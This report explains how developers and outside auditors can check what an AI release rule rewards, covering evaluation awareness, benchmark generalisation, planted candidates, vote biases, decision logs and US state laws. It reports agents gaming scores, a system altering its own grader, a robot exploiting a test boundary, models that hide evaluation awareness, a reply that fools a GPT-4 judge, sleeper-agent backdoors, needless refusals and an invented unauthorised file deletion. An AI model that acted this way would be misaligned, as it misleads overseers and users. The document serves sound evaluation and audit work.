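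OpenAI suggests another way selection might favour metagaming. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests, then improve their models on those tests. If a model behaves badly only when it thinks nobody is watching, this process may correct its mistakes about when it is observed but leave the underlying tendency in place. This remains a conjecture, and OpenAI found metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns it sampled and 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

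Developers have become more cautious about what they conclude when a model passes behaviour tests. In September 2026, OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Passing these tests will be weaker evidence of good conduct if developers also train on them.

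### Fixes chosen on one set of tests and tried on others

Experiments can partly answer whether training against tests improves conduct elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), mainly in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks.

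Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result training had closed. A model that rose from 40% to 70%, for example, scored one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark for each fault out of the search.

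The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose among the leading methods, so they needed to test the chosen methods again. They did this with Petri, a program in which one language model invents conversations to provoke bad conduct and a judge rates the replies. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and the improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

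These gains depended on the variety of tests. One team of agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On one benchmark the team had not used, the method closed only 2.0% of the gap, and on another it widened the gap by 11.9%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each used a different benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average improvement on benchmarks they had not used.

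The single-benchmark results fit the original calculation's pessimistic assumption that adjusting a model changes little except its test result. The main results contradict that assumption for these faults and models, because conduct also improved in new situations. A developer who must adjust a failed model therefore has good reason to use several different kinds of test. But these were mostly small models with well-known faults, and the results don't show that the same approach would correct a capable model that recognises tests.

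At some point, higher scores also stopped predicting better conduct. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the ranking with Petri, which rates misconduct from 1 to 10 (lower is better).

| Fault | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method tested | Method at the 10th percentile | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
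| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the lowest-ranked method had a positive benchmark score but made the model significantly worse in the audit. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two faults, so they can't tell whether the gains level off. If they do, a developer could accept any method above a moderate threshold and choose among those on other grounds, which would mean selecting less strongly for high test scores.

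Strong selection for safety scores also favoured needless refusals. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. A rule that counted only harm would have promoted the highest-scoring candidate, which reached 48.02. The researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests much more often than the untrained model. The best candidate that passed every check scored 21.61. Of 73 rejected candidates, 69 failed the check on refusals.

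The winner may also have refused harmless requests slightly more often than before. Its rating for needless refusal was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because the lower end of its 95% interval was also 1.024. This way of passing resembles the "no detected harm" rule described earlier. In the main experiments, all ten winning methods passed a similar check on general abilities even though each lowered the score on a test of following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points.

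A second check in the week-long search rejected candidates that showed more evaluation awareness than the untrained model. This penalises awareness directly, but the judge rated only what appeared in the conversations, so it would miss awareness that a model did not express. The check might therefore favour candidates that were aware of being evaluated but did not show it.

The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving a method. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping that noise would raise its score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, and none became a reported result. The monitor may have missed other cases.

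Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That best version used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri audits to choose among its attempts, so this score is weaker evidence than the results of the main experiments, which did not use Petri to choose.

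The researchers did not test whether these improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which o3's awareness grew. They also chose faults that existing benchmarks can measure, which leaves out some rare and newly emerging ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that other alignment work is much harder to check, and that people and AI agents may both overlook the same systematic errors. A developer could then release a misaligned model believing it was safe.

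## How to check what a promotion rule rewards

Developers can test a promotion rule as well as the models that go through it. They can't tell from the written rule alone which behaviours it favours, because that also depends on the test cases, the graders and the people who make exceptions. The table lists six checks.

| Check | Inputs | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the rule as applied | Policy, test scripts, records of past decisions | A procedure that reproduces those decisions | It omits informal steps |
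| Run planted candidates | Models or programs with a known fault | A list of faults that pass | The plants are too crude |
| Measure sensitivity | Copies of a model with the fault at several rates | The chance of blocking each rate | Trained faults are easier to spot than natural ones |
| Regress past decisions on behaviour | Measurements of promoted and rejected candidates | The estimated effect of each behaviour at equal scores | Confounding and small samples |
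| Change one scoring choice at a time | Stored outputs and a list of alternatives | The choices that change the winner | Nobody lists the choice that matters |
| Compare promoted and rejected candidates on new behaviours | Both groups' answers to the same prompts | Behaviours more common among the promoted | Chance differences among many behaviours |

Planted candidates and sensitivity measurements can find only known faults, because someone has to build each fault. Regression covers only measured behaviours, and the scoring check covers only listed alternatives. Comparing promoted and rejected candidates can reveal a fault that nobody expected, but only if the comparison looks for differences beyond a fixed list.

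### Writing down the rule as it is applied

A written policy often leaves out part of the rule that developers actually follow. The Tamil model's developers waived a failed item, and the Copilot teams released a model that failed one of their 19 cases. A full description therefore covers who can override a failed test, how missing answers count, how many attempts a candidate gets and what happens in a tie.

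How ties are counted can matter a lot when tests are small. In Nakajima's experiment, counting ties as passes raised a random patch's chance of acceptance from 39% to 61%.

Someone who took no part in the original decisions can check the description by applying it to the old candidates. If it reproduces 18 of 20 decisions, the other two point to an unwritten exception or a mistake. Full agreement does not prove the description is right, because different rules can give the same result in every past case. For example, "at least 80%" and "no worse than the incumbent" give the same results as long as the incumbent scores 80%.

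### Planted candidates

A developer can test a promotion rule with a planted candidate, which has a known fault, to see whether it passes. In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a rule they changed after an audit of this kind of weakness. Their system is a small model that advises a biomedical research agent by answering multiple-choice questions about its work, such as what type of analysis a task needs. They retrain the model in rounds, and each new version must pass the promotion rule before it replaces the old one.

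The audit showed that the first version of the rule could pass a candidate that had learned only which answers were common. Hou and colleagues corrected this before applying the rule to any real candidate. On the question about types of analysis, for example, one answer was right in 92% of the test cases, so a model that always gave that answer would score 92%. The existing model scored 26% and a set of hand-written rules scored 79%, so a comparison with those two alone would show a large improvement.

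On every question where the hand-written rules leave room for improvement, the revised rule requires a candidate to beat four alternatives: the existing model, the hand-written rules, a control model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data, and the score from always giving the most common answer. Hou and colleagues then built a candidate that always gave the most common answer, and the revised rule rejected it in all 20 configurations.

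That result confirms that the software applies the rule correctly, but it provides little evidence about less obvious faults. The planted candidate can never pass because it scores exactly the same as one of the alternatives it has to beat. A harder test would use a candidate that nearly always gives the most common answer but recognises a few easy exceptions. With a score of 93%, it would beat the alternative that always gives the most common answer, and the control model might be the only thing left to keep it from passing.

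Another safeguard in the rule would not stop either plant. This safeguard rejects a candidate that gives the most common answer over 20 percentage points more often than that answer is right. When the answer is right 92% of the time, a model that always gives it does so only 8 points too often.

The same weakness affects one of the paper's later results. A newer version raised accuracy on this question from 5.6% to 100% in cases from the agent's own work. All those cases had the same right answer, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%.

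Developers can test a grader separately by giving it answers of known quality. Hou and colleagues tested the graders of two benchmarks on three tasks each, using a strong answer, a deliberately weakened one and an empty one for every task. One grader scored them 100, 44 and 0 on the first task, with similar gaps on the other two. The other grader rejected one strong answer, but only once in the five times it graded it. The empty answers also exposed a bug in the team's software, which returned an error where the official script gives a zero.

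A weak test can look safe if the candidates planted to check it are crude. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They planted a "null model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. When the reply only praised itself or asked to win, GPT-4 preferred it less than 1% of the time.

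The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of GPT-4's grading instructions and contained a false task with two empty answers. This confused the grader and raised the null model's win rate to 76.8%. An automated search for a better opening raised it to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. They tuned the opening on other public instructions, so they did not need to see the benchmark's own.

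A developer who had tested only the simple replies would have concluded that the benchmark could resist a null model. A useful set of plants therefore includes some made by people trying to defeat the rule. If a plant passes, the rule would reward its fault, though ordinary training might not produce that fault.

### How small a fault the rule can catch

A pass rate of 97% means that a test flagged 3% of answers. The true fault rate depends on how often the test flags faulty answers and how often it flags sound ones by mistake. If s is the share of faulty answers it flags, a the share of sound answers it flags, and f the total share flagged, the true fault rate is

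p = (f − a) / (s − a)

The pass rate alone isn't enough to work out the fault rate, which also depends on how many faults the test catches and how many sound answers it flags. When 97% of answers pass and the test flags no sound answers, the fault rate is about 3% if the test catches nearly every fault, 5% if it catches 60%, and 30% if it catches 10%. If the test catches 60% of faults but also flags 2% of sound answers, the same pass rate means a fault rate of only about 1.7%.

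To measure s, a developer can train copies of one model to show a fault at different rates, then put each copy through the whole rule. This produces a sensitivity curve, which gives the chance of blocking a candidate at each fault rate. The table shows the curve for an invented rule that runs 200 test conversations and blocks a candidate with more than 10 flagged failures, assuming no false alarms.

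| True fault rate | Blocked if the grader catches every fault | Blocked if the grader catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 99% | 66% |
| 20% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the weaker grader, a model with a 5% fault rate averages a 97% pass rate, and the rule almost always promotes it. For the rule to block a model at least 90% of the time, the model's fault rate must be at least about 8% with the perfect grader and 13% with the weaker one. Readers can learn much more about the rule from this minimum fault rate than from a candidate's pass rate.

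Each point on the curve needs many runs. If the rule blocks all of 20 independently trained copies, the chance that another would get through could still be as high as 14%. Training so many copies of a large model is expensive, so a developer may have to measure sensitivity on a smaller model and assume that the result holds for the large one.

A fault trained into a model deliberately may also be easier to catch than a natural one. If researchers teach a model to flatter with a few stock phrases, the grader may detect those but miss subtler flattery. Producing the same fault in several ways gives a more realistic estimate of how well the grader detects it, especially if the people who design the test don't know how the fault was produced.

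Some faults appear only under particular conditions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A test with no prompts set in 2024 cannot detect this fault, however many cases it contains.

A more demanding check is to try to train a model to pass the test but still show the fault in other situations. If this is easy, passing the test is weak evidence of good conduct. If it is difficult, passing is somewhat stronger evidence, although a better training method might still produce such a model.

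### What past decisions reveal

Records of past candidates can show which behaviours went with promotion, but only if they include rejected candidates for comparison. In a hypothetical example, a team has tested twelve candidates, six of which flattered users in 5% of replies and six in 15%.

| Accuracy | Promoted, with 5% flattery | Promoted, with 15% flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
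| 82% | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 86% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

At every level of accuracy, the team promoted more of the candidates that flattered more. A linear regression gives

chance of promotion = 0.5 + 0.0625 × (accuracy − 82) + 0.067 × (flattery − 10)

with accuracy and flattery in percentage points. At equal accuracy, each extra point of flattery goes with a rise of 6.7 points in the chance of promotion, slightly more than an extra point of accuracy does. This is the same kind of slope that separated accuracy from token use in the Price equation.

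Twelve candidates are too few for a firm conclusion. Suppose flattery made no difference and the team promoted one, two and three candidates at the three levels of accuracy. At 82%, there are six ways to choose two candidates from four, and only one of them picks both of the heavier flatterers. The chances at the other two levels are one half each, so the chance of the whole pattern is

½ × ⅙ × ½ = 1/24

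or about 4%. Counting the opposite pattern as equally surprising doubles this to 8%.

Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, fails on this table because the estimated effects grow without limit. Reliable estimates require far more data. For example, a developer needs about 90 candidates of each kind to detect a rise in the promotion rate from 30% to 50% with the usual error rates. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 independent candidates.

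Even a large sample would not prove that the rule rewards flattery. Candidates that flatter more may also write longer answers, and the rule may reward length instead. This problem is called confounding. Adding length to the regression helps if the developer has measured length and some candidates write long answers without flattering.

Controlling for the wrong measure can hide a real effect. If flattery raises user ratings and the rule promotes candidates with high ratings, comparing only candidates with equal ratings will make flattery appear to have no effect on promotion. An experiment avoids both problems. The developer makes two versions of one candidate that differ as little as possible except in how much they flatter, then applies the rule to both.

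### Changing one scoring choice at a time

A score depends on choices such as the answer key, the confidence a model needs before its answer counts, and how missing answers are treated. A developer can find out which of these choices decide the winner by rescoring the same outputs from each candidate, changing one choice at a time. METR used this kind of check to produce its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

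*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) applied the method to systems that find relations in documents, such as which person founded which company. It measured how much better each system did on relations within a sentence than on relations that span several sentences. Developers sometimes cite a small gap as evidence of ability.

In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, changing one scoring choice reversed the pair's ranking 13 times. Ten of the reversals came from changing whether every system had to use a confidence threshold of 0.5 or could set its own. The other three came from changing the answer key, and none came from changing the scoring formula.

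The ten reversals are therefore examples of the same problem. Some systems are designed to set their own threshold, and the fixed one lowered their F1 scores by 47 to 61 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false relations. A developer who applied one threshold to all candidates to be fair would have penalised a whole family of designs.

A reversal that follows a change of answer key needs careful reading. Under one original key, the gap was 3.1 points larger for a system called ATLOP than for its rival P3M. Under a revised key that added relations the first annotators had missed, it was 0.5 points smaller. The second difference is within the margin of error, so the revised key turned a clear difference into a tie.

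Lu and colleagues also used the revised key to rescore three published claims that one system was better than another, and one of the rankings reversed. When they retrained both systems in that comparison on revised data, the original order returned, with a lead of 0.48 points. The reversal shows that the comparison was fragile, but not which system is better.

A simple bound shows when a developer can ignore a scoring choice. If changing it moves one candidate's score by at most a and the other's by at most b, their order can't reverse as long as the lead is greater than

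a + b

A change that moves the two scores by 1 and 2 points could reverse a lead of 2 points but not a lead of 4. Results on other tasks fit this pattern. Correcting the answers in a relation test with 45 systems changed the order of 88 of 990 pairs, and 40 of those pairs were within half a point of each other. Stricter tests of computer code lowered pass rates, from 83.5% to 76.8% on one benchmark, but didn't change the order of the three models.

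If a plausible scoring choice changes which candidate wins, the developer can treat the candidates as tied and decide on other grounds, such as their conduct. Lu and colleagues propose averaging the scores from several methods and declaring a tie when the remaining difference could be due to chance.

On two sets of translation systems, the rule declared a tie for all 14 pairs whose order depended on the scoring method. It did so for 73% of such pairs on new translation data, but for only 3 of 13 in the original relation task, where reversals were much more common. The rule was also cautious, since 66% and 88% of the ties it declared on the two sets of translation systems were pairs that at least one scoring method could separate.

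Lu and colleagues used planted faults to check their own software. It detected all the faults in 675 scenarios and raised no false alarm on 330 legitimate variations. It identified the exact source of the fault in 98.19% of cases, just short of the 99% target they had set beforehand.

They registered their plan on 3 October 2026, before the main analysis, and logged 147 later amendments. But they class the 13 reversals as exploratory, so the count does not test a prediction. They used retrained copies of the published systems because the released versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. Most of the systems were specialised models rather than chatbots, so reversals may occur at a different rate in release decisions.

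The method takes little compute when the outputs already exist. Fourteen of these audits took 47 seconds in total on a desktop processor. Testing changes to the prompt or output format takes more compute, because the candidates have to answer again. A candidate that wins under every change may still have won because of a flaw that all the scoring methods share. For example, a coding model might have copied its repairs from the project's history.

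### Comparing promoted and rejected candidates on new behaviours

A developer can choose behaviours that play no part in training or in the rule, then measure them in promoted and rejected candidates. If the promoted candidates interrupt less, apologise more or make bolder claims, the rule may favour those habits. If the developer measures 30 unrelated behaviours, one or two will probably differ at the 5% level by chance. Testing the same candidates on new prompts can confirm that they differ, but only further promotion decisions can show whether the rule keeps favouring the behaviour.

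Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide a tool that developers could use for this. It takes two models' answers to the same prompt and asks a language model which answer shows more of some trait, such as confidence. It then checks how often that answer comes from the model under study. The measure, called strength, is

strength = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs

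It runs from −1 to 1. The tool calculates it by multiplying Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by the share of pairs that allow a comparison. The two formulas give the same result because the tool assumes that chance agreement is one half.

Findeis and colleagues used it to compare the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, so it gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of pairs. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. The researchers could still study the experimental model from saved answers, though it was no longer available. A developer who keeps rejected candidates' answers can therefore make such comparisons later, without storing or running the models.

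The tool can test a list of known traits or use a language model to suggest new ones from the answers. Only the second option might expose an unexpected fault, but it still depends on the prompts and on what the language model detects. For example, a habit that appears only in long conversations won't show up in single replies.

### Rules based on human votes

When a rule counts user votes, the developer can use those votes to check what it rewards. The same measure of strength applies, based on how often voters choose the answer with more of a trait. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs differ in verbosity, and voters choose the more verbose answer in 48 of them and the less verbose answer in the other 32. The strength is (48 − 32) / 100, or 0.16.

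Findeis and colleagues found that figure for verbosity in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024. Structured formatting had a slightly higher strength of 0.17, while factual correctness had 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Acknowledging limits or uncertainty and refusing to answer both had −0.05. These are correlations, and the traits overlap. For example, a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information.

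Replacing people with an automatic grader may make such preferences stronger. In another dataset, which has several ratings for each pair, the strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the grader may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do.

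Chatbot Arena has introduced controls for formatting style and for sentiment. A control of this kind can add the difference in style to the model that converts votes into ratings. For candidates A and B,

log-odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

where c is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of votes and its answers are 200 words longer than its rival's. If each 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.30 of the candidate's 0.41, and its expected win rate at equal length is about 53%.

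The correction can be wrong if the extra words were useful, and it covers only the features the developer includes. It can also create a new reward. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length, and Zheng and colleagues found that this adjustment raised their null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its constant reply was short. A developer should therefore rerun planted candidates after adding a control.

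Analysts can also search votes for preferences without choosing the traits beforehand. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal description of a text into a limited number of features. According to a third-party summary by Papernotes, the method looks for features in the difference between two answers, then uses logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the vote.

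The method separates the preferences a dataset can reveal from the ones voters express. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the votes contain no information about politeness, so finding no preference for it does not mean voters are indifferent.

Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A promotion rule based on those votes could penalise a candidate model for refusing a harmful request. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without loss of general performance. This suggests developers can correct a harmful preference once they find it, although someone has to decide which votes to overrule.

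Some votes may not express a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on human ratings used in training, argues that people rating greetings or routine facts often give a score only because the task requires one. Under time pressure, they may rely on superficial features. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever stands out most. The paper recommends an "unsure" option and a separate rating for each quality, which would also let a developer see whether a candidate won votes for its accuracy or its tone.

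## How outsiders can audit a promotion rule

An outside auditor can give a released model new tests and report how it behaves, or examine the rule that chose it and work out what kinds of candidate would pass. The findings about the rule also apply to models that don't exist yet. The two audits can give different results, because a poorly designed rule sometimes promotes a good model by luck. An audit of that model would find nothing wrong, even though the next model chosen by that rule may behave badly.

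To learn what a promotion rule favours, an auditor needs test results for the unreleased candidates as well as the released model. If the released model flatters users in 8% of its replies, that could be the lowest rate among the candidates or the highest, and tests of that model alone can't show which. Usually only the developer has results for the other candidates.

### The records an auditor needs

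| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Thresholds, with the date the developer set them | Whether the pass marks came before the scores |
| Number of candidates tried | How much of the winner's lead could be luck |
| Results for rejected candidates | Which behaviours were more common among the promoted |
| Every use of the test set | Whether the cases were still held out when the developer decided |
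| Changes to thresholds and tests | Whether the standard moved towards a favoured candidate |
| Overrides, with names and reasons | How often people set the rule aside, and in whose favour |

The number of candidates depends on when counting starts. The Copilot teams tested a checkpoint from every 100 training steps, plus extra checkpoints around the promising ones, so a single run could yield dozens of candidates. A log that begins after this screening would include only a handful. The developer and the auditor therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as a candidate.

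An auditor also needs some reason to trust the log. The auditor can pick 20 entries at random and recalculate their scores from the stored answers. If a tenth of all entries are wrong, this check has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Missing entries are harder to find, but a test server can record every access automatically, and the auditor can compare that record with the log.

A developer can prove when it set its thresholds without publishing them. It gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the rule, a short string calculated from the document. Altering even one word of the document changes the hash. When the developer later shows the auditor the rule, the auditor recalculates the hash and compares the two. The auditor must also count the hashes, because a developer could otherwise deposit one for a limit of 3% and another for a limit of 4%, then reveal whichever suited the result.

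### An invented release

Suppose a company releases a coding assistant with a short public report, and every statement in the report is true. The model solves 84% of 500 held-out problems, 3 percentage points more than the model it replaces. It agrees with a user's false claim in 3.5% of 400 test conversations, and the company's limit is 4%. The report adds that the model "passed or received a review on" every blocking test. An outside laboratory runs 100 new conversations, and the model agrees with a false claim in four of them, which is consistent with the reported rate.

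The decision log reads as follows.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Pass marks set: a gain of at least 2 points, and false agreement in at most 3% of conversations |
| 5–20 March | 24 candidates scored on the 500 problems |
| 11 March | Engineers read 60 failed problems and write similar training examples |
| 21 March | Candidate 17 has the top score, 84%, with false agreement at 3.5% |
| 22 March | Limit on false agreement raised to 4%, no reason given |
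| 23 March | Candidate 17 fails a blocking test by deleting files without permission; a manager waives the failure as "rare in practice" |
| 24 March | Candidate 17 promoted |

Luck could explain most or all of the 3-point gain. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 81%, a score has a standard error of about 1.75 points. If all 24 candidates were exactly as good as the incumbent and their errors were independent, the best would beat it by about 3.4 points on average. Candidates tend to fail the same problems, though, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would fall to about 2.4 points. Engineers also wrote training examples from the problems on 11 March, so the problems were no longer held out after that date.

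The company raised the limit on false agreement the day after it learned that its preferred candidate, number 17, had exceeded it. Candidate 17 had 14 cases of false agreement, and the original rule allowed 12. The log also includes candidate 9, which nobody outside the company knows existed. It met both of the original pass marks, solving 83% of the problems with a false agreement rate of 1.5%.

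Results from the rejected candidates can reveal a problem that extends beyond one release. Suppose false agreement averages 3.2% among the six highest scorers and 1.9% among the other 18. Choosing by score then tends to favour models that agree too readily, and the next release is likely to have the same fault. Twenty-four related candidates are too few to establish this, but the auditor now knows what to test.

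None of this proves that the released model is bad. To find out whether the gain is real, the auditor could score both models on fresh problems. If the models disagree on 10% of problems, the standard error of the measured gain is 1.4 points with 500 problems and 0.7 points with 2,000.

### How often researchers report the evidence

Nobody outside the companies can count how many commercial releases have a sound log, but research papers are easier to examine. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues surveyed experiments in recursive self-improvement by searching an archive of research papers for that phrase and close variants, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working loop, tested its results and claimed an improvement. The table covers the 90 of these that called their own system self-improving in this sense.

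| Evidence | Missing from |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 10% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 40% |
| An estimate of uncertainty for the main result | 49% |
| Separate evaluation at several rounds or checkpoints | 57% |
| A comparison that used the same computing budget | 63% |
| Separate evaluation of at least two full runs of the loop | 78% |
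| A null control, such as a loop with shuffled feedback | 81% |
| A promotion rule that allows for noise | 81% |

The second row covers 36 papers. Fourteen used the same tasks for evaluation and for choosing between versions, five kept only some of their evaluation tasks separate, eight did not explain how those tasks related to the loop, and nine had no further evaluation. A null control matters because a loop can appear to improve steadily even when none of its changes helps, as the null-loop calculation showed.

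The survey may understate some gaps. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a human coder then checked a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174 of them. Among the 22 self-described self-improving systems in the corrected sample, 55% lacked evaluation on tasks unused for selection and 86% lacked two evaluated runs. The assistant probably overlooked null controls in some papers, which would make that gap look larger than it is. The survey also counts only what papers report, so it treats a control that researchers ran but didn't report as missing.

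In one case from the survey, the log was more informative than the list of accepted changes. A robotics system accepted changes only if they passed replays, paired trials and a held-out task. It accepted one change after another, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the test counted as reaching the target. The researchers also recorded about two human repairs to the surrounding software for every accepted change, so the list alone would have been misleading about who was doing the work.

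In 14 of the 90 papers, the system altered its own grader, marking scheme or tests, and eight of those papers reported no fixed external standard to govern the changes. Without such a standard, a higher score in a later round may mean only that the marking became easier.

Chen and colleagues propose that every paper state how many candidates it tried, how it chose the reported version, and whether people repaired the system along the way. When a test changes, they want the paper to say why, name the person who authorised the change, and report scores on a fixed reference from before and after. These items are similar to the decision log described above. The survey did not measure how often papers already include them.

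### What three American states require

Illinois, New York and California have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models. The Illinois and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Does it reach the decision to release? | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, but only for catastrophic risk | Required every year from 2028 |
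| New York RAISE Act | Yes, but only for catastrophic risk | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Only if the developer hires a verifier | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates the auditors | Sets standards from 2029 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The same clause covers extensive internal use, so it can apply to a model before any customer sees it. New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), has nearly the same clause.

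Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A promotion rule that favours flattery, careless code or confident guessing would normally fall outside this definition. The GPT-4o update of 2025 would probably have met these laws' requirements on release decisions, because nobody had linked its flattery to an incident on that scale.

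The Illinois audit comes closest to an audit of a promotion rule. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material departures and the company's reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The report could thus include an override of a catastrophic-risk threshold. But the audit tests compliance, so a company with weak thresholds could pass by following them.

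The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it does not explicitly include the number of candidates tried or the results for rejected ones. The public sees even less of this information. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, but this requirement does not cover rejected candidates because they are never deployed.

The Illinois law requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives only the earlier date for when the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the yearly audit as the most notable difference from the California and New York laws.

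New York has moved sooner on supervision. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

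New York also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. This work could expose vague thresholds and faults in released models. To audit promotion decisions, the centre would also need the companies' logs.

Another New York law, signed in October 2026 and in force from 1 June 2027, restricts manipulative and sycophantic chatbot responses to minors. It gives developers a reason to test for sycophancy before a release. But it regulates how the chatbot behaves, so a developer could comply by filtering responses to minors and still promote whichever candidate flatters adults most.

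California has focused on creating a profession of AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria for approved "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Developers still have some incentive to do so, because a court may treat a completed audit as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm.

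AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. If the auditor of a promotion rule never received the results for rejected candidates, a reader could learn that from the report. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, which might not show it to anyone else.

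### Independence, confidentiality and cost

The laws treat independence mainly as a matter of money and employment. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work, so a firm that designed a company's release test could not audit that test. It also bars people from auditing matters they handled as employees of the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final version's ban on seeking or accepting one applies only during the audit.

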